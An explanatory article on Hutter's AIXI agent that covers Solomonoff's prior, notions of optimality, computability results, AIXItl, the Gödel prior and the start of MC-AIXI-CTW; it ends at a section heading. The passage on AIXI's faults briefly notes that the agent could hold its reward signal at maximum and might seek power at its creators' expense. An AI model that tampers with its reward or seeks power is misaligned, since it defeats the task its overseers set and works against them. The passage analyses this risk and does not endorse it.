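# Proposed fixes for AIXI: computable approximations, other priors and discounts, and the search for a sound general agent

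## What is AIXI, and what is wrong with it?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that pursues reward in an unknown environment, assuming little about that environment except that some computer program could simulate it. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction with sequential decision theory. Solomonoff's theory gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Sequential decision theory defines the best action for an agent that already knows the probabilities of the outcomes. The name joins "AI" to ξ (xi), the Greek letter for the agent's predictive model.

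Nobody can run AIXI, because it would take unlimited computation, so it serves as an ideal. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, called it a gold standard for practical general-purpose programs to aim at. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, still treat it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, though they grant that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, is more reserved, saying that AIXI describes a strong AI in the abstract and should not be read as a plan for building one.

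Most of the proposed repairs change one part of the definition and keep the rest, so it helps to see the parts separately.

### Actions, observations and rewards

AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent, which means it learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step $t$, the agent picks an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Leike gives the example of a robot. Its actions are the movements of its motors and the data it sends over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or a checking module. Rewards can be very sparse; a chess program, for example, might get none until the game ends.

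The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the sequence of actions and percepts before step $t$. A policy π maps each history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. An environment ν maps each history and action to probabilities for the next percept. The true environment μ is the one the agent is actually in.

Most reinforcement learning theory simplifies the problem by assuming that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past, and often also that the agent can recover from any mistake. AIXI is defined without these assumptions. The next percept may depend on something that happened a million steps ago, and the environment may contain traps that the agent can never escape.

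### Short programs count for more

If the agent knew μ, it would only have to plan. Since it does not, it needs a way to assign probabilities to all the environments it might be in. Solomonoff had solved the corresponding problem for pure prediction, where the task is to guess the next symbol in a sequence.

Take a universal Turing machine $U$, a machine that can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin as its program. Solomonoff's prior is the probability that the output begins with the string $x$:

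$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The formula adds up the weights of all programs $p$, however long, whose output starts with $x$. Each program's weight is one half to the power of its length in bits, $\ell(p)$, which is the chance that the coin flips produce that program. Each further bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth and a 30-bit program about a billionth.

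As a method of prediction this works remarkably well. Suppose that some program of length $\ell$ generates the sequence. Then, by a bound that Leike gives, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about $1.4\,\ell$ errors over the whole infinite sequence. For a program of 1,000 bits that is fewer than 1,400 errors, ever. The choice of $U$ matters little here, since a program for one universal machine runs on another once it has a translator of fixed length in front of it. That adds a constant to the bound. (The constant can be large.)

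There is a wrinkle in $M$ that follows AIXI around. Some programs print a few symbols and then fall silent, either because they halt or because they compute forever without printing again. Say that programs holding half of the remaining weight go on to print 0, programs holding three tenths print 1, and the rest never print anything more. The predictions for the next symbol then add up to 0.8. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure. It satisfies

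$$\nu(x) \ge \sum_a \nu(xa)$$

which is to say that the probability of $x$ is at least the total probability of all its one-symbol continuations. An ordinary probability measure has equality everywhere. It would be convenient to throw the silent programs out at the start, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain why nobody can: no algorithm can determine which programs define proper probability measures.

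### The mixture ξ

To get from prediction to action, Hutter gave the programs an input. Each candidate environment now receives the agent's actions and returns percepts. The mixture is the weighted average of all of them:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

The left side is the probability of seeing the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which the environment assigns no probability. On the right, $w(\nu)$ is the prior weight of environment $\nu$, which in AIXI is proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\nu$. Hutter wrote this mixture as a sum over programs in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), with weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ for each program $q$.

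As percepts come in, the weights shift by Bayes' rule:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}$$

An environment gains weight if it gave the actual percepts a higher probability than the average did, and loses weight if it gave them a lower one. If a deterministic environment predicted different percepts, its weight drops to zero immediately.

### Value, and the policy that maximises it

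Reward can go on forever, and an infinite sum of rewards may have no finite value. A discount function γ deals with this by attaching a weight $\gamma_k$ to the reward at each step $k$, such that all the weights together have a finite sum. Let $\Gamma_t$ be the sum of the weights from step $t$ onward. The value of policy π in environment ν, after history $h_{<t}$, is

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right]$$

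The value of π in ν is the weighted sum of the rewards π receives from the present on, averaged over everything that might happen and divided by the weight that remains. This division keeps every value between 0 and 1, so values at step 10 and step 10 million are on the same scale.

The usual discount is geometric, $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$ for some number γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, rewards more than 459 steps ahead carry less than one per cent of the total weight, so the agent's effective horizon is 459 steps for a tolerance of one per cent. This horizon stays constant under geometric discounting but can grow over the agent's life under other discount functions.

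AIXI is now quick to state. It is the policy with the highest value in the mixture:

$$\pi^*_\xi = \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

For an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and no discounting, Hutter's 2009 paper spells the whole thing out in one line:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum is the total weight of all programs that would produce a given full sequence of percepts, past and future, in response to a given sequence of actions. The bracket is the reward still to come in that sequence. The alternating sums and maxima then work backwards from the end of the agent's life. At the last step, the sum averages over what the environment might do, and the maximum selects the best action. The same calculation is repeated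 for each earlier step, back to the present.

This formula counts only programs that keep producing percepts up to step $m$. If a program falls silent earlier, the formula ignores the rewards it had already produced. Leike showed that this form does not in general maximise expected reward, and later work uses the value function above, which counts each reward as it arrives. Leike regards the change as a minor technical correction.

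The value function treats lost probability like death, with no more reward once a program has stopped. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with an environment, without scaling to values between 0 and 1, where action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has a one-in-two chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. With discount weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth ⅔, so the agent chooses action 1. However, Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a program's stopping has anything to do with real danger to the agent. They think it is just as natural to interpret the lost probability as ignorance about what comes next. That interpretation requires a different rule for averaging, and one version of such a rule includes the standard value function as a special case.

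### One decision by hand

Suppose there are only two candidate environments, A and B, and A's program is two bits shorter. This makes A's prior weight four times B's, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The agent has two actions, left and right, and each reward is either 0 or 1. In A, left gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and right does so with probability 0.2. In B, the probabilities are 0.1 for left and 0.9 for right. The agent acts for two steps, and both rewards count equally.

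The expected first reward is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for left and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34 for right. A Bayes-optimal agent must also consider how it could use what it learns from the first action to choose the second. With the best second action in each case included, starting with left has a value of 0.784 and starting with right has a value of 0.556, so the agent goes left.

Say the reward turns out to be 0. The update is this:

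| Environment | Prior weight | Probability of reward 0 after left | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69 |

Going left now has an expected value of 0.31 × 0.9 + 0.69 × 0.1, or about 0.35, and going right has 0.31 × 0.2 + 0.69 × 0.9, or about 0.68, so the agent goes right. AIXI does the same calculation with infinitely many environments and, usually, a far longer future. It chooses every action by weighing all the environments, rather than settling on one and acting as if it were true.

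### What it learns about its own policy

The main thing early work established about AIXI concerns prediction. Let the agent follow any policy π at all in the true environment μ, as long as μ is one of the environments in the mixture. Then

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability one, on the histories that π produces in μ. So the value that the mixture gives to the agent's own way of acting approaches the value that this way of acting really has. Hutter proved a version of this in his 2005 book, with convergence in mean, and Leike proved the form given here. The name for it is on-policy value convergence.

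The proof starts from the fact that ξ is a weighted sum that includes μ, so it gives every history at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that μ gives it. Any event with positive probability under μ therefore has positive probability under ξ. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 shows that this is enough to make the predictions of ξ about the entire future approach those of μ. A value is the average, under those predictions, of a number between 0 and 1, so two values cannot differ by more than the predictions do.

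All of this holds along the path that the agent actually takes. In a variant of the example, left gives a reward of exactly 0.5 in both environments, while right gives 0 in A and 1 in B, and B is the true environment. Going left teaches the agent nothing, because the reward is the same in both environments. The weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2 forever, and the agent keeps estimating that going right is worth 0.2, when it is actually worth 1. Its prediction for its own policy is still perfect, since it expects 0.5 and gets 0.5.

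Whether a Bayes-optimal agent tries right depends on how much it values future reward. With geometric discounting, trying right once and then choosing the better action is worth 0.2 + 0.4γ under the mixture, which exceeds the 0.5 from never trying right only if γ is above 0.75. A patient agent therefore tries right at the first step, while an impatient one never does, which is optimal under its own beliefs. AIXI has no separate drive to explore, so it explores only when the expected gain under its mixture exceeds the expected loss.

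### What "optimal" can mean

Hutter's main claim in 2003 was that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program would learn or solve tasks significantly faster. He reasoned that AIXI's mixture ξ converges to the true environment μ, that the best policy for a known μ is optimal by definition, and that the analogous result holds for prediction. He also acknowledged that error bounds like those for prediction cannot hold for an agent that acts. Six years later he wrote that "a convincing notion of optimality is still lacking". Researchers have since used several notions of optimality, and much of the argument over AIXI depends on which one they mean.

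AIXI is Bayes-optimal by construction, meaning that it has the highest value in its own mixture of environments. As Genewein and colleagues put it, AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent gets a higher expected reward under this prior. The strength of this guarantee therefore depends on how good the prior is.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the property doesn't guarantee that AIXI performs well.

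Asymptotic optimality does not mention the prior at all. It asks whether the agent, in each environment of the class, eventually does as well as anyone could from where it stands. Write $\Delta_t$ for the shortfall at step $t$, the best achievable value from the current history minus the value of the agent's policy:

$$\Delta_t = V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$$

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a strong and a weak form, and Leike's thesis adds a form in between the two in spirit:

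- Strong: $\Delta_t \to 0$ with probability one. From some point on, the agent's shortfall stays as small as one likes.
- In mean: $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t] \to 0$. The expected shortfall vanishes, so large lapses may keep happening as long as they become less and less probable.
- Weak: $\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\Delta_k \to 0$ with probability one. The average shortfall over the agent's life so far vanishes, so large lapses may keep happening as long as they take up a shrinking share of the time.

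The strong form implies both of the others, but neither of them implies it. Suppose an agent with geometric discounting plays perfectly, except that at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on it takes a detour that loses reward. It fails the strong form because the detours never end. It also fails the in-mean form, because the detours follow a fixed schedule and so their probability does not shrink. It passes the weak form because they become rare. If the agent instead begins such a detour at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, its expected shortfall goes to zero, so it passes the in-mean form. It still fails the strong form, because with probability one it makes infinitely many detours.

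All three definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current history. An agent that has entered a trap where every action gives a reward of 0 therefore has a shortfall of 0 from then on, and counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is probably unavoidable when learning in environments where mistakes cannot be undone.

### Five faults

AIXI is uncomputable. Leike proved that it is not even limit computable, contrary to what Hutter wrote in 2009, so no program that keeps revising its answer is guaranteed to converge to AIXI's choices.

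AIXI's behaviour depends on its prior, which in turn depends on an arbitrary choice of universal Turing machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) cites the "dogmatic prior" as an example. Under this prior, AIXI follows a mediocre policy forever because it is nearly certain that any deviation would lead to endless punishment.

AIXI explores too little. Hutter conjectured that it was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

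AIXI is modeled as separate from its environment and connected to it only through actions and percepts. Because AIXI is uncomputable and considers only computable environments, none of those environments can contain AIXI or another agent like it.

AIXI also has reason to control its reward. If its actions can affect the mechanism that produces the reward signal, it can get more reward by holding that signal at its maximum than by doing the intended task. Wyeth and Hutter add that maximising expected reward would arguably lead AIXI to seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward the creators chose.

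## How close can a computer come to AIXI?

No computer can run AIXI, but AIXI could still serve as a target if computers could get closer to it the longer they ran. This is possible for only some uncomputable quantities. It took fifteen years to work out whether AIXI is one of them, and the answer depends on how the value function treats programs that stop producing output.

### Degrees of uncomputability

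The arithmetical hierarchy sorts yes-or-no questions by how "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. One such question is whether a program p halts, meaning whether there is a number of steps after which p has stopped. Running p long enough will confirm a yes, but no amount of running can confirm a no, because p might halt at the next step. The class Σ₁ consists of questions of the form "is there a k such that ...", where a program can check the condition for any given k. Π₁ consists of questions of the form "is it true for every k that ...", with the same kind of condition.

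Harder questions combine these phrases. Whether p halts on every input is a Π₂ question, because it asks whether for every input there is a number of steps after which p has stopped. Σ₂ questions start with "there is" instead, and each further alternation between the two phrases raises the level by one. The class Δₙ contains the questions that belong to both Σₙ and Πₙ. Δ₁ is therefore ordinary computability, since a yes and a no can both be confirmed in finite time, and a program can search for both confirmations at once and stop when it finds one.

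Δ₂ is the class of limit-computable questions. A function $f$ is limit computable if there is a program φ that takes an extra number $k$, the effort spent so far, and satisfies

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\varphi(x,k)=f(x)$$

The halting question has this property. A program can answer "no" at first, run p in the background, and switch to "yes" if p halts. It changes its answer at most once and ends up right, though nobody can tell whether a "no" is final. No program of this kind exists for the question of whether p halts on every input. Such a program would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers any halting question correctly.

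Leike and Hutter (2015) argued in *On the Computability of AIXI* that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research. This is a weak requirement, since a limit-computable ideal may still take an enormous amount of time to approximate, with no way to tell when the approximation has become good. But if an ideal is not limit computable, no program's answers are guaranteed to settle on the right ones, however long it runs.

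Solomonoff's predictor, the part of AIXI that handles learning, is computable in the limit. A computer can approximate $M(x)$ by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ for each program $p$ that has printed $x$. The total rises towards $M(x)$ and never exceeds it. The estimated probability of the next symbol is a ratio of two such totals, so it can rise and fall as it converges.

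A tidier predictor would ignore all programs that eventually stop printing. The companion paper *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that this variant is not limit computable for some universal machines. A program can be left out only if it will never print again, and watching it run cannot establish that. AIXI's value function has the same problem.

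### Why AIXI is not computable

The proof that AIXI is uncomputable works by contradiction. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, a computable environment could run that program to predict AIXI's next action. This environment could give a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does exactly what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever after the first deviation.

AIXI always gets reward 0 in this environment because it never deviates from its own policy. By on-policy value convergence, AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so the value it expects falls towards 0. But the environment has some positive prior weight $w$ in AIXI's mixture, and its weight never falls below $w$ because it is deterministic and consistent with everything AIXI has observed. Deviating would earn 1 forever in this environment, so it is worth at least $w$ under the mixture. Once AIXI's expected value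 drops below $w$, AIXI would have to deviate, which contradicts the assumption that it follows its own policy. Leike and Hutter proved this result for every universal Turing machine.

### Ties between actions

Suppose a program estimates the values of going left and going right, and both estimates improve over time. If the true values are 0.61 and 0.60, the estimates eventually separate and the program settles on left. If both are exactly 0.60, the action with the higher estimate may keep changing forever. Left might be ahead by 0.603 to 0.601 at one stage and behind by 0.6004 to 0.6007 at a later one. The program never determines whether the values are exactly equal or differ by an amount too small to have shown up yet.

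When two actions are tied, the agent can take either without affecting its reward, but a program that keeps switching between them never converges to an action. Leike and Hutter proved that if the optimal value function lies in Δₙ, an optimal policy lies in Δₙ₊₁, so breaking ties can place the policy one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy than the value function.

Accepting a nearly optimal action avoids this problem. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is always less than ε below the best achievable value. To find such a policy, Leike and Hutter lay a grid with spacing ε/2 over the interval from 0 to 1. They look for the first combination of grid points that matches the value of every action to within ε/2, and choose the action with the highest grid point. There are only finitely many combinations, so the choice eventually stops changing, and the rounding loses less than ε in value.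 The ε-optimal policy is then at the same level of computability as the value function.

The agent loses little this way because the tolerance can shrink over time at any computable rate, say to 0.1 at step 10 and 0.001 at step 1,000, so that the shortfall under the agent's own mixture goes to zero.

### Rewards that count only if the world goes on

The other obstacle lies in the value function itself. The iterative value function, with which Hutter originally extended his one-line formula to an infinite horizon, is

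$$V^{\text{iter}}=\lim_{m\to\infty}\;\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{e_t,\ldots,e_m}\nu(e_{t:m}\mid h_{<t},\,a_{t:m})\,(\gamma_t r_t+\cdots+\gamma_m r_m)$$

The recursive value function is the later definition, which counts each reward as it arrives. In the same notation, it is

$$V^{\text{rec}}=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{m=t}^{\infty}\;\sum_{e_t,\ldots,e_m}\nu(e_{t:m}\mid h_{<t},\,a_{t:m})\,\gamma_m r_m$$

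The iterative version multiplies the whole sum of rewards by the probability that the environment is still producing percepts at step $m$, then lets $m$ grow without bound. The recursive version multiplies each reward only by the probability of reaching that reward.

Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives 0.01 and then zeros forever. An agent that uses the iterative value takes the 0.01. Leike and Hutter explain that this definition of value naturally adapts the search used by game-playing programs, and that it causes trouble only because semimeasures allow an environment to end.

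An instance of their construction shows how this affects computability. An environment behaves like AIXI's usual mixture until the observations have spelled out a number $n$. The agent then has two actions. The safe action gives a reward of ½ at every step forever. The risky action gives a reward of 1 at each step $k$, but only after the environment has run program number $n$ on input $k$ and the program has halted. If program $n$ halts on every input, the rewards never stop. If it runs forever on even one input, the environment stops responding at that step, and everything earned before then is worth zero under the iterative value.

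To choose well in this environment, the agent has to know whether program $n$ halts on every input, which is a Π₂ question. Leike and Hutter build a universal mixture that gives this environment so much weight that the right action is better by at least ⅛. Even an agent that may pick any action whose value is within 1/9 of the best must therefore answer the question correctly, so this version of AIXI is not limit computable even approximately.

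The recursive value removes the problem. A program can count each reward as soon as it establishes that the environment reaches that step. Since rewards are never negative, further computation can only add to the total. Like Solomonoff's next-symbol probabilities, the value after a given history is then a ratio of two quantities that a program can approach from below, so it is limit computable. In the iterative version, more computation raises the estimated probability of reaching a given step, while looking further ahead lowers it, and no program can determine which effect will be larger.

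These are the results for AIXI, along with those for an agent that already knows its (computable) environment:

| Agent | Horizon | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI, iterative value | Infinite, discounted | Δ₄, Π₂-hard | Δ₃, Π₂-hard |
| AIXI, iterative value | Fixed lifetime | Δ₃, Σ₁-hard | Δ₂, Σ₁-hard |
| AIXI, recursive value | Either | Δ₃, Σ₁-hard | Δ₂, Σ₁-hard |
| Agent that knows its environment | Either | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |

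The Δ entries are upper bounds, so each problem is no harder than its entry indicates. "Σ₁-hard" means the policy could be used to answer every Σ₁ question, including every halting question. The lower bounds for AIXI hold for particular universal machines.

Leike and Hutter therefore reached their goal. ε-optimal AIXI with the recursive value is limit computable, with an infinite horizon and for every universal machine. The last row of the table shows that an agent that knows its environment can compute a nearly optimal action outright, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from learning.

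The proof that AIXI is not limit computable covers only the iterative value with an infinite horizon, on a universal machine constructed for the proof. For exactly optimal AIXI with the recursive value, the bounds in the table leave a gap and do not rule out limit computability. Ties do raise an exactly optimal policy to the Π₂ level in one constructed environment with a fixed tie-breaking rule, but that result does not cover AIXI's own mixture.

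Wyeth and Hutter later showed that, for suitable non-negative rewards, a program can approach the value of a fixed policy from below, which is a stronger property than limit computability. They add that this doesn't directly improve the result for ε-optimal AIXI, and that updating on new percepts often destroys the property. Leike and Hutter showed that the same methods also give a limit-computable agent that explores enough to be weakly asymptotically optimal.

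None of this yields a usable program, because a practical agent must act by a deadline. Hutter had already written that a program could produce outputs that converge to AIXI's action, but far too slowly for any direct practical use.

### AIXItl: a version with a time limit

AIXI's definition ignores how much computation a problem takes. Hutter gives decryption as an example. The function that decrypts a message from its public key has a very short description, so AIXI needs little information to learn it, even though computing the function means factoring an enormous number.

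*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), the paper in which Hutter introduced AIXI, also proposes a bounded version that runs all programs up to a certain length, for a certain time each, and takes the best output. The *t* and *l* in the name AIXItl are the limits on time and length.

The obvious way to approximate AIXI on a computer is to limit the mixture to environments with programs of at most $l$ bits that run in at most $t$ steps, and plan in their weighted average. Brute-force planning goes through every sequence of actions and percepts up to the horizon. With 2 actions, 4 percepts and a horizon of 20 steps, there are $8^{20}$ such sequences, about a billion billion, and the $2^l$ environments multiply the work again. Hutter also found the resulting guarantee uninteresting. In chess, the agent would be guaranteed to beat any player that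 searches all moves by brute force within time $t$, but such players are very poor.

He therefore applied the limits to policies instead of environments. A policy program may use any trick it likes to choose its actions, as long as it is short and fast enough. This raises the problem of how to tell which policy is best, since the value of a policy under ξ is itself uncomputable. Hutter's answer is to have every program $p$ output two things in each cycle $k$, an action and a number $w_k$ that estimates the program's own value from there on. A program could output a huge number regardless of how good it is, so he admits only programs with a proof that this never happens. The condition, which he calls a valid approximation, is

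$$\mathrm{VA}(p):\quad w_k \le V^{p}_{\xi}(h_{<k})\quad\text{for every cycle } k \text{ and every history } h_{<k}$$

The estimate may be too low, but never too high.

AIXItl uses a formal proof system and limits the length of programs to $l$, their time per cycle to $t$ and the length of proofs to $l_P$. It then works as follows.

1. Write down every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it encodes a proof of VA(p) for some program $p$. Keep the programs for which it does.
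2. Throw out all programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. Put a timer on the rest. If a program has no output after $t$ steps in some cycle, stop it and enter an estimate of 0 and an arbitrary action for it.
4. In each cycle, give every remaining program the actual history and collect its estimate and its action.
5. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate.
6. Receive the next percept and go back to step 4.

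The first three steps happen once, before the agent starts to act. In the later steps, a program must be able to continue from a history it would not have produced, because another program may have chosen the earlier actions.

Some programs can produce useful estimates backed by proofs because a program can approach the value from below, which is also why the recursive value limit is computable. One admissible program runs the candidate environments for a million steps, adds up the rewards and outputs the sum as its estimate. Another does the same for a billion steps. Hutter shows that these estimates converge to the optimal value as the number of steps grows.

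Proofs can also save computation. Suppose the most important environment program is short but very slow, and a longer program computes the same thing quickly. A policy program with a proof that the two are equivalent can establish a high value without running the slow one.

### The theorem and what it costs

Take any program $p$ of length at most $l$ that needs at most $t$ steps per cycle and for which there is a proof of VA(p) of length at most $l_P$. Hutter's theorem is that AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of $p$, in every cycle and after every history. He calls AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than every such program. AIXItl itself depends on the three limits but not on $p$, and its costs are:

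- Length of AIXItl's own program: of order $\log(l\cdot t\cdot l_P)$
- Set-up, paid once: of order $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps
- Each cycle: of order $t\cdot 2^{l}$ steps

The set-up time comes from checking $2^{l_P}$ strings at about $l_P^2$ steps each, and the time per cycle comes from running up to about $2^l$ programs for $t$ steps each.

A 100-bit program takes up 12.5 bytes, less than most e-mail addresses. With $l = 100$, the factor $2^l$ in the formula is about $1.27\times10^{30}$. If each program gets a million steps per cycle and the computer does a billion billion steps per second, a single action takes about 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe. Each additional bit in $l$ doubles this time. For programs of up to one kilobyte, $2^l$ has more than 2,400 digits.

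The set-up takes even more computation. A proof about a program has to include the program, so $l_P$ must exceed $l$, and Hutter expects it to be much larger. Even if $l_P$ is only 1,000 bits, checking the proofs takes about $10^{307}$ steps. He points out that this one-time set-up takes more computation than all the cycles in any reasonable lifetime, so the bound per cycle has limited practical meaning. He writes that one could, at best, implement AIXItl directly for toy environments.

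### The best of the provable programs

Hutter informally takes the theorem to mean that if any computable solution to the problems of AI exists, then AIXItl is one. The theorem supports a weaker claim, because AIXItl ranks programs by their estimates of their own value, not by how well they do. If program A goes left with an accurate estimate of 0.55, and program B goes right with an estimate of 0.30 but a true value of 0.90, AIXItl follows A and goes left, even though B would do better.

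Almost any program can get onto the list, since an estimate that is always 0 is trivially valid. Such a program might play superb chess, but its action will never be chosen over that of a program with a positive estimate. To have its action chosen, a program needs a high estimate, computed within the time limit and backed by a short enough proof. Hutter concedes that some programs may produce good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them. He doubts that good decisions above a certain level of complexity are ever made without any process of justification. But he grants that this justification might not translate into a bound on expected reward under ξ, which is what AIXItl requires. A good chess player can give reasons for a move without being able to derive such a bound from the weights of all possible environments. Some programs may also produce estimates that are always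 valid, but with no proof of their validity, or only one longer than $l_P$.

An estimate is a lower bound on the reward a program would collect if it stayed in control, but AIXItl may switch to another program in the next cycle. Hutter gives the example of taking over someone else's chess game halfway through, when it is usually hard to continue their strategy. He expects no such problem if the agent's task divides into loosely connected episodes, as when a better player takes over for the next game. In general, though, the theorem is about estimates in each cycle, and it doesn't guarantee that AIXItl will collect at least as much reward as each program on its list would have collected alone.

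Critics object that AIXItl is brute-force search combined with a proof search. Any intelligence it shows comes from a program it found by trying all of them, and the construction offers no faster way to find a good one. Hutter largely agrees. He describes the proof construction as "blind exhaustive search" and calls it inferior to human thinking, though only in computation time. He considers the rule for selecting among the programs the real contribution, since running all programs side by side was a familiar idea. He suggests replacing the enumeration with better theorem provers or genetic algorithms, but expects that removing the factor $2^l$ without giving up universality will be very difficult.

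Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) takes the use of proofs further by describing a program that can rewrite its own code. This program, called a Gödel machine, searches for proofs about its future performance and makes a change when it proves that the change would be an improvement. It needs an initial problem solver, and the paper suggests one of Hutter's methods, which it describes as typically sub-optimal. The machine could later replace that method's exhaustive search, but only after proving that doing so would improve its performance.

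### The Gödel prior

Because AIXItl relies on proofs, it can also fail in a way that AIXI cannot. Leike constructed a universal machine for which step 1 of AIXItl finds no programs, whatever the three limits are. He called the result the Gödel prior, after Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any sufficiently rich formal system has statements it can neither prove nor disprove.

Let the formal system be Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Let $q$ be a program that lists all the theorems of Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds a contradiction. Assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, $q$ never halts. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that $q$ never halts, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible.

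An ordinary universal machine $U$ can be changed slightly into a machine $U'$ that runs $q$ for $k$ steps before producing its output for cycle $k$. If $q$ has halted, $U'$ outputs an estimate of 2, which is too high for any policy because values never exceed 1. Otherwise it does what $U$ would have done.

Since $q$ never halts, the two machines always behave identically, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this. It can prove that if $q$ halts, every program overestimates its value at some point, so VA(p) is false for every $p$. If it could also prove VA(p) for even one program, it could prove that $q$ never halts, which it can't. Therefore no proof of VA(p) exists for any program, the list stays empty, and AIXItl never has an action to take.

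The change does not affect AIXI, because its mixture depends only on what the machine does, and $U'$ does the same as $U$. It causes trouble only for an agent that has to prove things about the machine. Leike himself classes $U'$ as an unnatural machine. A designer who knew about the problem could add the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom, which would be enough to prove that $q$ never halts. But the same construction would then work against the enlarged system, since Leike's argument applies to every formal system that cannot prove its own consistency. Hutter had expected AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's as the limits on time, program length and proof length grow, but Leike's argument shows that it does not on this machine.

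### A simpler approximation

Leike's verdict is that AIXItl is "needlessly complicated". Since ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable, there is already an algorithm that keeps improving its answer. Stopping that algorithm after a fixed amount of computation gives a computable version of AIXI with no formal system and no proofs, and as the budget grows it converges to AIXI within the tolerance ε. Leike adds that one could speed it up with Hutter search, a general method that looks for provably faster ways of computing the same thing, which would bring it close to AIXItl again. (Speed priors take another route and build the cost of computation into the prior, by giving slow programs less weight.)

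AIXItl can be compared with every qualifying program at a fixed budget, but only in terms of provable estimates. The simpler algorithm gets arbitrarily close to AIXI if it runs long enough. For some universal machines, however, no computable rule can determine how long it must run before its action is within ε of the best, because such a rule would make ε-optimal AIXI computable and thereby solve the halting problem.

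## Can a working program approximate AIXI?

AIXItl searches through every short program and would need billions of years to choose one action. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng et al., 2010) presents an agent that considers a much smaller class of hypotheses and runs on an ordinary workstation. The agent keeps the structure of AIXI's formula but replaces the two parts that make it impossible to compute.

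AIXI learns by using a mixture over all programs. Veness and his co-authors replaced this with a mixture over prediction suffix trees, which are simple models with a limited memory, because a method called context tree weighting can average over them exactly and quickly. AIXI plans by searching exhaustively through all possible futures. They replaced this search with ρUCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search that samples some of the futures and concentrates on the promising ones. The resulting agent is called MC-AIXI-CTW.

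The change to the mixture is easy to see when the two are written side by side:

$$\text{AIXI:}\;\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})\qquad\quad \text{MC-AIXI-CTW:}\;\sum_{M}2^{-\Gamma(M)}\,P(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m},M)$$

MC-AIXI-CTW replaces AIXI's sum over environments with a sum over trees $M$, and penalises each one by $\Gamma(M)$, the length of a code that describes the tree's shape.

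### Predicting one bit at a time

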